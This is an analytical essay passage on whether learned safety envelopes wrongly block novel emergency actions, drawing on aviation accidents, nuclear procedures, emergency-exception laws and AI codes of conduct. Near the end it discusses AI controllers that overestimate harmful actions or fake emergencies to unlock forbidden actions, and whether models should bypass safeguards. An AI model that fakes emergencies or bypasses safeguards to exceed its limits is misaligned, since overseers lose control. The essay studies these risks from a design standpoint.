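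*Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) cites studies in which pilots had to intervene to manage malfunctions on about 20 percent of flights. Aviation Week reports an estimate by Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, that pilots kept flights safe from malfunctions nearly 49 million times between 2007 and 2016, out of 266 million flights. The estimate extrapolates from a safety program's observations to jets worldwide. Most of these interventions were presumably routine.

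Nobody has measured how many of the 49 million required an action with no precedent. If one in a million did, there were about 49 such cases in ten years, or five a year across the world's airlines. An airline could then operate for decades without one, and its own records would not show that a learned envelope would block the right action in such a case.

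## When departures from practice fail, and how the two errors compare

An envelope that blocks a correct new action once in several decades may still be worth having if it stops enough bad actions in between. Under Premise 4, however, the false rejections do more harm than the envelope prevents. To test that premise, we need to compare the rescues with accidents in which crews departed from standard practice and made things worse.

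### Crews that made things worse

Sarter and colleagues compare five airliner flights that lost power from both engines. Everyone survived on TACA 110, Air Transat 236 and Scandinavian Airlines 751. Many people died on the other two flights, both in twin-propeller ATR 72s.

TransAsia flight 235 took off from Taipei on February 4, 2015. Thirty-seven seconds later, a faulty unit feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so that they gave no thrust. The pilots misdiagnosed the problem and, without cross-checking, shut down the left engine, which was working. Of the 58 people aboard, 43 died. A twin-engine airliner can normally climb on one engine, so the crew would probably have done better to leave the left engine running.

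On Tuninter flight 1153, in August 2005, the fuel gauges came from a smaller aircraft and showed plenty of fuel when the tanks were empty. The engines stopped 100 seconds apart at about 22,000 feet. The pilots glided toward Palermo for 16 minutes, repeatedly trying to restart the engines, and came down in the sea 23 nautical miles from the airport. Sixteen of the 39 people aboard died. Sarter and colleagues describe no departure from procedure by this crew. Trying to restart a stopped engine is standard practice, but it couldn't work without fuel, just as reducing load can't work at the cooling plant when the load controls have failed.

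Sarter and colleagues emphasize communication and calm as the main differences between the better and worse outcomes. Altitude probably mattered too. Five selected flights can't show how often departures from procedure do harm.

In several other accidents, as on TransAsia 235, pilots used ordinary controls at the wrong moment. In 1994, the captain of a commuter aircraft approaching Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, took an ignition light to mean that an engine had failed, then didn't follow the engine-failure procedure. The accident killed fifteen people and led AIA and AECMA (1998), the American and European aerospace industry associations, to study cases in which pilots mishandled a single benign engine malfunction.

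*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports that the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during a stall in 2009 and overrode an automatic safety system. In a stall the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, so the pilot has to push the nose down. On Air France flight 447, also in 2009, the autopilot disconnected because of unreliable airspeed readings. One pilot raised the nose to as much as 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft later stalled and crashed. Pruchnicki, Key and Rao (2019), in *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events*, describe a private pilot in LaGrange, Georgia, who was surprised by a glider and its tow plane on an intersecting runway. The pilot made excessive control movements, and the aircraft stalled, killing everyone aboard. The glider and tow pilots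 said that no evasive action had been necessary.

The table shows what two kinds of learned envelope would probably have done in these cases.

| Accident and action | If the record stores single actions | If the record links actions to situations |
|---|---|---|
| TransAsia 235: shutting down the working engine | Allows it | Blocks it, if the record shows which engine failed |
| Tuninter 1153: restarting engines without fuel | Allows it | Allows it, since the gauges showed fuel |
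| Colgan 3407: pulling back in a stall | Allows it | Blocks it, if the record identifies stalls |
| Air France 447: raising the nose | Allows it | Uncertain, because the airspeed readings were unreliable |
| LaGrange: violent evasive maneuver | May block it because of its size | Probably blocks it |

Most of these were familiar actions wrongly applied, so an envelope that checks single actions would have prevented few of the deaths. An envelope that links actions to situations would have prevented more, but it would also have blocked many of the successful rescues. The crew who steered United 232 by thrust and the pilot who shut down TransAsia's left engine both used ordinary engine controls in a combination that normal practice excludes.

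### When a practiced emergency comes as a surprise

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies in the form used in training, and all 18 responded correctly to every one. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributes this to routine drills, which he says give pilots no practice in recognizing an emergency in the many forms it can take.

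Landman and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, note that the earlier experiment did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. They gave 20 airline pilots the same simulated stall twice, once with warning and once by surprise, in varying order. For the surprise stall, they told the pilots to expect a test of sensory illusions and, just as the stall began, asked them to rate their motion sickness. The researchers scored four parts of the recommended recovery, such as pushing the nose down first. Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised, and none met more. Yet all 20 recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit.

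These results show two problems with using human records to set limits for emergencies. Drill records are consistent and nearly free of errors, so an algorithm can fit a tight envelope to them, but that envelope may depend on cues that look different in a real emergency. Records of real emergencies have more realistic cues but also contain more mistakes. Keeping only the runs that ended well wouldn't remove the mistakes, since every surprised pilot in the stall experiment recovered, even those who made mistakes. An envelope that required all four parts of the recovery would have flagged many attempts that worked.

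The experiments also support a limited use of envelopes. Part of the pilots' difficulty was recognizing what was happening, and startle doesn't affect a computer. A computer that can reliably identify a stall or a failed engine can keep a confused crew to the trained response.

### How often improvised responses help

Nobody seems to have measured how often improvised responses help or harm in aviation, medicine or firefighting. The nearest figures come from the NASA review that Paries and Somvang cite. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) gives the counts behind the review's percentages. Of 107 voluntary reports, 22 described "textbook" emergencies, which usually involved one malfunction, a good checklist and plenty of simulator practice. People handled 19 of these well, but only 6 of the other 85.

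The difference is large, but the 7 percent success rate in the second group doesn't measure how often improvisation works. The division was between textbook and other emergencies, so some crews in the second group may have had a checklist. The 79 poorly handled cases also include problems with checklists and other materials, and with the responses of people outside the cockpit, so a crew with a misleading checklist is counted alongside crews that improvised badly. The figures show that unfamiliar emergencies are hard to handle, but not that most of the new actions people try in them are wrong.

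Macpherson, Breslin and Akinci (2021), in *Organizational Learning From Hidden Improvisation*, interviewed 59 firefighters in a large British fire service about 34 incidents in which crews improvised. Most of the improvisation stayed hidden from managers, partly because crews feared censure. Managers tended to discover it when it was frequent, large in scale or connected to other breaches of procedure. Macpherson and colleagues also cite a study of emergency room staff who broke protocol to protect patients and then concealed it. An envelope learned from official records in such workplaces would be closer to the rulebook than to what people actually do.

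The 34 incidents can't be used to estimate a success rate either, because they are the ones that firefighters were willing to discuss, and most involved attempts to save lives. Macpherson and colleagues mention a failure too, the sinking of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, whose captain improvised in a way that endangered the passengers. Accident files over-represent such failures. Samu and Kiernan point out that the familiar claim that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents leaves out the incidents that crews prevent.

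### Comparing the losses

Although the success rate is unknown, we can calculate how high it would have to be. Let g be the share of blocked new actions that are good, G the average gain from a good one over the fallback, and L the average loss from a bad one relative to the fallback. Blocking all of them pays when

(1 − g) × L > g × G

or, equivalently, when g is less than L / (L + G).

In a routine case, suppose g is 0.05 and G and L are both 1. Of every 100 actions blocked, 95 would have been bad and 5 good. The envelope prevents 95 units of loss and forgoes 5 units of gain, so it is clearly worthwhile. With equal stakes, it would remain worthwhile as long as fewer than half the blocked actions were good.

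When the fallback in an emergency is nearly hopeless, a bad action can add little to the loss. At the cooling plant on the night of the double failure, reducing load loses 10,000 and flooding loses 100, so G is 9,900. If a bad new action adds 10 to the loss from the fire and g is still 0.05, blocking 100 new actions saves 950 and forgoes 49,500. If bad actions add nothing, L is zero, so blocking saves nothing and forgoes the gain from any good actions.

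| Case | G | L | Blocking pays if g is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine choice with equal stakes | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Double failure, where a bad action adds slightly to the loss | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Double failure, where a bad action closes the whole plant for good | 9,900 | 30,000 | 75% |

Premise 4 is therefore false in the routine case, but it is true in the second row if at least 1 in 500 of the blocked actions is good. Averaging over both kinds of situation can hide this. If a controller proposes more than 100 mistaken floodings for each correct one, blocking every flooding is better overall than allowing every one, so the envelope can look like a success even though the hall is lost. An envelope that could distinguish the two situations would stop the same mistakes and also save the hall.

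### Where the formula can mislead

The formula requires knowing how bad the fallback is, but a person or a controller can be wrong about that. The LaGrange pilot apparently believed a collision was imminent. Suppose that continuing straight ahead is fatal if the danger is real and harmless if it isn't, while a violent maneuver is fatal half the time either way. The maneuver then gains 0.5 of a life on average if the danger is real and loses 0.5 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile only if the danger is more likely real than not. Treating the fallback as hopeless would set L to zero and make any maneuver seem to have no downside.

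The value of g also depends on who proposes the action. A test pilot who has practiced something similar in a simulator probably has a higher g than a passenger, but experience isn't a reliable guide. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which some pilots with fewer flight hours drew successfully on past experience in an unexpected event, while some with more hours failed to. Once an envelope is in place, a plant's operators can't estimate g from their own records, because nobody sees how a blocked action would have turned out.

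An optimizer can make g much lower than the share of good actions available. Suppose that an emergency offers 1,000 new actions, of which 50 are good. A controller values all the good actions and 99 percent of the bad ones correctly, but it overestimates the remaining bad ones, about ten, so much that they look better than any good action. It will propose one of those ten, so its g is zero even though more than 99 percent of its estimates are correct. Without those errors, it would always propose a good action and its g would be 1. Engineers who estimated g by sampling actions at random would get about 0.05 in both cases.

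Irreversible harm raises L, sometimes enormously. In the last row of the table, a bad action closes the plant permanently and loses 30,000 in future work, so a new action would need at least a 75 percent chance of being good. The risk also accumulates over repeated actions. If each of 100 new actions has a 1 percent chance of closing the plant, the chance that it stays open through all of them is only 37 percent. But a fallback can also cause irreversible harm, as when it lets the hall burn or an aircraft crash. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to block new actions only where the fallback keeps a better outcome possible.

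### For and against accepting false rejections

Defenders of strict envelopes can argue that good new actions are rare, while opportunities for bad ones arise all the time. The envelope operates every day, including the many days when the fallback is adequate. People who believe they face an exceptional emergency are often mistaken about what is wrong, as on TransAsia 235. Hancock and colleagues advise pilots to avoid impulsive actions as far as possible, because these have proved counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. A powerful optimizer may also search out actions whose value it overestimates. If one of those could cause unlimited or permanent harm, stopping it may justify losing an occasional rescue. Standard responses also help people work together, because each person can anticipate what the others will do. Macpherson and colleagues note that improvisation can disrupt this coordination.

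Opponents can reply that the false rejections are concentrated where they do the most damage. In routine work, an envelope mostly blocks small improvements, but in a new emergency it may impose a fallback that is certain to fail. New kinds of emergency may also make up a growing share of the emergencies that remain. Hancock and colleagues describe the European aviation regulator's view that the industry has mitigated known causes of error wherever possible, leaving risks that are hard to anticipate. They add that the number of possible states in an advanced aircraft is growing too fast for anyone to write a checklist for each. Identical envelopes at 100 plants would also block the same correct action at all of them, whereas people don't all make the same mistake.

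The accidents also weaken the claim that learned envelopes prevent much harm, since many of the fatal actions were familiar. They do little to weaken the argument about optimizers, because a machine may generate actions that no frightened pilot would think of.

The case for accepting false rejections is convincing when the fallback is tolerable or a bad action could do far more damage than the emergency. It fails when the fallback is known to be hopeless and the possible harm from trying something else is small. Both sides therefore need reliable evidence about the fallback, perhaps more than they need an estimate of g. The United 232 crew had such evidence because the aircraft was rolling and did not respond to the controls, but the LaGrange pilot had only a glimpse of two aircraft on another runway.

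## Rules and designs that let a new action through

An envelope does the most harm when its fallback has no hope of working, so an obvious remedy is to loosen the envelope in those cases. Engineers and lawmakers have found several ways to do this, but each can also let bad actions through.

### Limits on results instead of actions

Manheim's following-distance rule limits the results of an action and leaves the choice of action open. The nuclear industry moved toward this kind of rule after the Three Mile Island accident. Until then, emergency procedures were event-based. Each covered one kind of accident, so operators had to diagnose the accident before they knew which procedure to follow. Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that even a correct diagnosis was little help if the prescribed equipment was broken or unavailable.

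Engineers call the replacement procedures symptom-based. Operators watch a short list of safety functions, such as cooling the core, and follow steps to restore whichever one is failing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted operators to be able to control an upset without first diagnosing its cause, according to its *Task HF4*.

At the cooling plant, an event-based manual might have one page for failed pumps and another for failed load controls, but none for both failing together. A symptom-based manual would tell operators to check whether the hall is losing heat and, if not, to try each way of removing it in turn: reduce load, switch pumps, flood the hall. Whoever writes this manual doesn't have to foresee the double failure, but does have to list flooding as an option.

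The new risk, which *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises, is that different accidents can produce the same symptoms and mislead operators. A broken thermometer can make a hall seem to be overheating whatever operators do to cool it. Operators who trusted it would work down the list and eventually flood the hall.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, recorded crews using the new procedures in 38 simulated emergencies at two nuclear plants. They concluded from what they saw that the procedures had not eliminated the need for operators to work out their own diagnosis and response. They also judged that the procedures had greatly reduced this need, but they had no comparison group using the old procedures.

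In one emergency, the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost their water supply. Crews restored it by an unusual route and then returned to an earlier procedure, which told them to close the valves the water was now flowing through. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. Another step called for starting safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor, if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. The pressure was below that limit for all seven crews that reached this step, but they skipped the injection because they attributed the drop to cooling they had caused.

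Five of the seven decisions not to start the injection were right. In the other two cases, the reactor was also leaking through a relief valve, so it needed the water. One of these crews started the injection later, when it met a different criterion. The other had still not started it when the exercise ended, though four of its five members knew the scenario and left the interpretation to the fifth. A limit that enforced the written step would have blocked all seven decisions, including the five correct ones.

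Following the procedure could also be a mistake. Five crews had a water level below 4 percent, which was a separate criterion for injection, although none had a leak. One started injection as instructed, three decided against it, and one never considered it.

NRC's *Task I.C* estimates that better procedures would reduce the frequency of core melts in one common type of reactor from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation. The analysts assumed that operations staff would make 30 percent fewer errors, so the estimate does not show whether errors actually fell.

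### Exceptions for emergencies

Another remedy is to keep the ordinary limits but let a particular person break them in an emergency. US law allows pilots and reactor operators to do this, and the international collision regulations allow ships to do so.

| Rule | Who may depart from the rules | When | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.3(b), aviation | The pilot in command | In an in-flight emergency, "to the extent required to meet that emergency" | The pilot, who must send a written report if the FAA asks for one |
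| 10 CFR 50.54(x), nuclear reactors | The company that holds the license, with a senior operator's approval | When the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no adequate permitted action is apparent | The company, which must notify the NRC within an hour |
| Rule 2(b), collisions at sea | Any vessel, in practice whoever is in command | When a departure is "necessary to avoid immediate danger" | The vessel's owner, master and crew |

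The reactor rule is the most useful model for envelope designers because it takes the permitted alternatives into account. A company may depart from its license only if no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". This is close to judging whether an action was correct given what was known beforehand, so operators are not in the wrong merely because investigators find a permitted solution a month later.

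Approval must come before the action, but it need not take long. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve the action, so the decision need not go to headquarters. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* applies the same rule to reactors licensed under newer regulations.

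The person who invokes such an exception may be wrong about the emergency, as the pilots were at LaGrange and on TransAsia 235. One safeguard is to have someone else declare it. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets reactor operators depart from their licenses in a national security emergency, but only Congress or the president can declare one. This prevents a mistaken operator from invoking the exception, but it would be far too slow for a fire. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how operators can ask the regulator not to enforce a rule in cases that are not emergencies, such as when following the rule would force a shutdown with no safety benefit.

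People may also fail to use an exception when they should. In another of Roth and colleagues' simulated emergencies, a caution in the procedure gave crews discretion to start safety injection if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realize this, and the majority let conditions get worse until they reached a criterion with explicit instructions. Fear of punishment could have the same effect. According to an NRC paper on the proposed reactor exception, Commissioner Roberts urged the agency to consider the circumstances carefully before taking action against a company that had used it. The collision regulations create the opposite pressure. Rule 2(a) makes sailors answerable for neglecting any precaution that special circumstances require, so an officer who follows the ordinary rules can still be at fault for a collision.

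The cooling plant's envelope could include a similar exception that unlocks the flood valves when two independent thermometers show the hall getting hotter, neither pump is moving water, a minute of load reduction has had no effect, and a senior operator approves. The first three conditions test whether the fallback is failing, and none of the four depends on whether anyone has flooded the hall before. A controller might fake an emergency to flood the hall for a bad reason, so these readings should come from instruments it cannot alter.

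### Written rules for AI models

Under two AI companies' written rules, a model should generally stop rather than improvise. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

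Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. It explains the reasons for most of its guidance and has only a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can always obey these prohibitions by refusing to act, so no situation can force it to break one. Under the constitution, Claude should still have a strong default toward conventional behavior. If it cannot see how to do a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it report this than bypass a safeguard.

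Both companies therefore treat an unfinished task as an acceptable fallback, and for most of what language models do, it is. A user may lose an afternoon if a model fails to finish a program, but a model that bypasses security controls to finish it could do much more damage. The same rule could lead to serious damage if the model were running the cooling plant without permission to open the flood valves. The model would presumably report the emergency and leave the valves closed, and the hall would survive only if somebody responded in time.

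Anthropic's constitution contains a small emergency exception. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. The exception overrides the business's restrictions, but only for a response that Anthropic chose in advance.

There are good reasons not to give a model the pilot's broader power. A pilot is aboard the aircraft and can lose their license for misusing the exception, while a model has no comparable stake. Many copies of a model may also share a mistaken idea of what counts as an emergency, and people can invent emergencies to talk a model out of its rules. These arguments are weaker when the evidence of an emergency comes from secure instruments and the exception covers only a few actions.

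### Asking a person in time

A system can ask for help whenever it is uncertain, instead of relying on a list of exceptions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's pessimistic imitator does this. They proved a limit on how likely the imitator can make any event that would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge all along. This guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it does not make a rescue more likely than it would be with the operators in charge. It also applies to an ideal imitator, which Cohen and colleagues say they lack the tools to test.

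Asking for help also takes time, even when everyone is already in the control room. In Roth and colleagues' transcripts, one supervising operator asked whether to start safety injection and settled on a plan just over two minutes later. Another crew reached a similar decision and had the technical advisor's agreement almost three minutes later. Its members were still checking the evidence five minutes after that. Someone at a remote site would probably need longer, because they would first have to find out what was happening.

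The United 232 crew had 44 minutes, so they could easily have fitted in a three-minute discussion. The TACA crew would not have had time for one after they spotted the levee, and neither would Dodge at Mann Gulch.

The time available for a human decision is the time until the loss, minus the time the action needs to work. If the hall will burn in ten minutes and flooding takes four minutes to cool it, the operator must decide within six minutes. An operator who needs two minutes to reach the controls and three to consult a colleague has one minute to spare, but one who needs five minutes to reach the controls and the same three to consult would decide two minutes too late.

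The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited, and some blocked intersections. A system could instead act at the deadline unless someone objects. Given the plant's losses, this is worthwhile even if a fire is fairly unlikely, but it would let a faulty controller flood the hall whenever the staff were too busy to object. Acting without an answer is safest where independent instruments have already confirmed the emergency.

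### Envelopes that grow with evidence

An envelope can also expand as a system gains experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a runtime filter that learns a model of the system while an agent trains and regularly updates its limits. In one example, a 100-liter water tank must not run empty or fill up. The filter learns from past failures which valve movements to block, and it can also block untried movements that its model treats as similar.

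At first such a model has little data, and the standard learning algorithm often classed safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues therefore required more evidence before the algorithm treated two cases as similar, and allowed actions that the agent had never tried. In their experiments, the filter significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training, but it can learn about some kinds of harm only after they happen. At the cooling plant, it would allow flooding on the night of the double failure but could also allow it the first time a thermometer broke.

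Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, take the more cautious approach of keeping an action out until the data support it. Their method looks for a set of situations from which the system can stay inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. It estimates this probability from recorded data and makes the estimate more pessimistic where it is more uncertain. The uncertainty about an action is

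σ = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

where φ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the situation and the action. The matrix V summarizes the features in the record, and it grows as the record does.

In the simplest case, each action has its own feature, and σ is 1/√(n + 1) for an action with n recorded uses. Reducing load has been used 9,000 times, so its σ is about 0.01. Flooding has never been used, so its σ is 1, the highest possible value, and it will probably stay outside the envelope. If the features instead describe how each action removes heat, flooding may share them with recorded actions and have a low σ even though it has never been used. The method takes the features as given, so the engineers have to be right that these features determine what happens.

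The method also needs an initial safe set, and it guarantees nothing once an accident has pushed the system outside the set. Its main theorem applies to a set chosen independently of the data. Engineers who use the same data to find a set and to certify it may pick one that looks safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore describe repeated updates during operation as a practical procedure without the full guarantee. Using fresh data for the final check would reduce this problem.

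For flooding, the fresh data would probably have to come from a simulator. If flooding failed 1 percent of the time in the simulator, 300 simulated floodings would all succeed only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 successes in a row are good evidence that the simulator's failure rate is below 1 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator omits something that would stop flooding from working, such as rust in the valves, even a million more successful runs would not change that chance.

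The simulator has to represent the new action, the broken equipment, the timing and the instrument readings correctly. The readings matter because people and controllers use them to judge whether an action is working. The crews in Roth and colleagues' study had little experience with the unusual water supply, so they could not tell how much of the pressure drop it should cause, which made the leak harder to detect. Some checks are possible only on real equipment. For example, the plant's engineers could test the flood valves each year by sending the water into a drain, which would reveal rust that no simulation would show.

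### Leaving one emergency out of the record

Engineers can measure how often an envelope rejects good new actions by removing one type of emergency from its training data and testing the envelope on that emergency. At the cooling plant, they might remove every record of a leaking pipe, including drills, and train the envelope on the rest. Experts would then sort possible responses to a leak into good and harmful ones, and the engineers would count how many of each the envelope blocks.

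Suppose the experts approve 40 responses and judge 60 harmful, and the engineers test two envelopes.

| | Strict envelope | Looser envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses blocked, out of 40 | 30 (75%) | 8 (20%) |
| Harmful responses passed, out of 60 | 6 (10%) | 24 (40%) |

The claim that learned envelopes reject new actions regardless of merit implies that they block the same share of good and harmful responses. The strict envelope blocks 75 percent of the good responses and 90 percent of the harmful ones, a difference of 15 percentage points. The looser envelope blocks 20 percent of the good responses and 60 percent of the harmful ones, a difference of 40 points, so it is better at telling the two apart.

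Which envelope is better still depends on the stakes. Switching from the strict envelope to the looser one lets through 22 more good responses and 18 more harmful ones. If the controller proposes every response equally often, the switch is worthwhile when the average gain from a good response is more than about 82% (18/22) of the average loss from a harmful one. With the earlier figures for a double pump failure, the looser envelope is clearly better, unless a harmful response would close the plant permanently.

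A real controller will not propose every response equally often, and may favor a harmful one whose value it overestimates. So engineers should also run the controller with each envelope in place and record what it does, including the results of the fallback.

One such test is weak evidence about other emergencies. If the 40 good responses were a random sample, blocking 30 of them would put the true blocking rate between about 60 and 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But all 40 are responses to a leak, and the rate for an electrical fault could be very different. Engineers would need to repeat the test with many types of emergency, leaving out one type at a time, and they could still test only the types that somebody had thought of.

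Kim and colleagues' maze experiment and Nakamura and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car trained without right turns already did parts of this. But both withheld only ordinary tasks or maneuvers from training, and neither compared good emergency responses with harmful ones.

The crews studied by Roth and colleagues departed from the injection step correctly five times and incorrectly twice, which gives a small example of the comparison for a written procedure. The researchers knew which reactors were leaking, but the crews had to infer it from ambiguous readings. Experts who label responses for the test should therefore see only the information that would have been available at the time.
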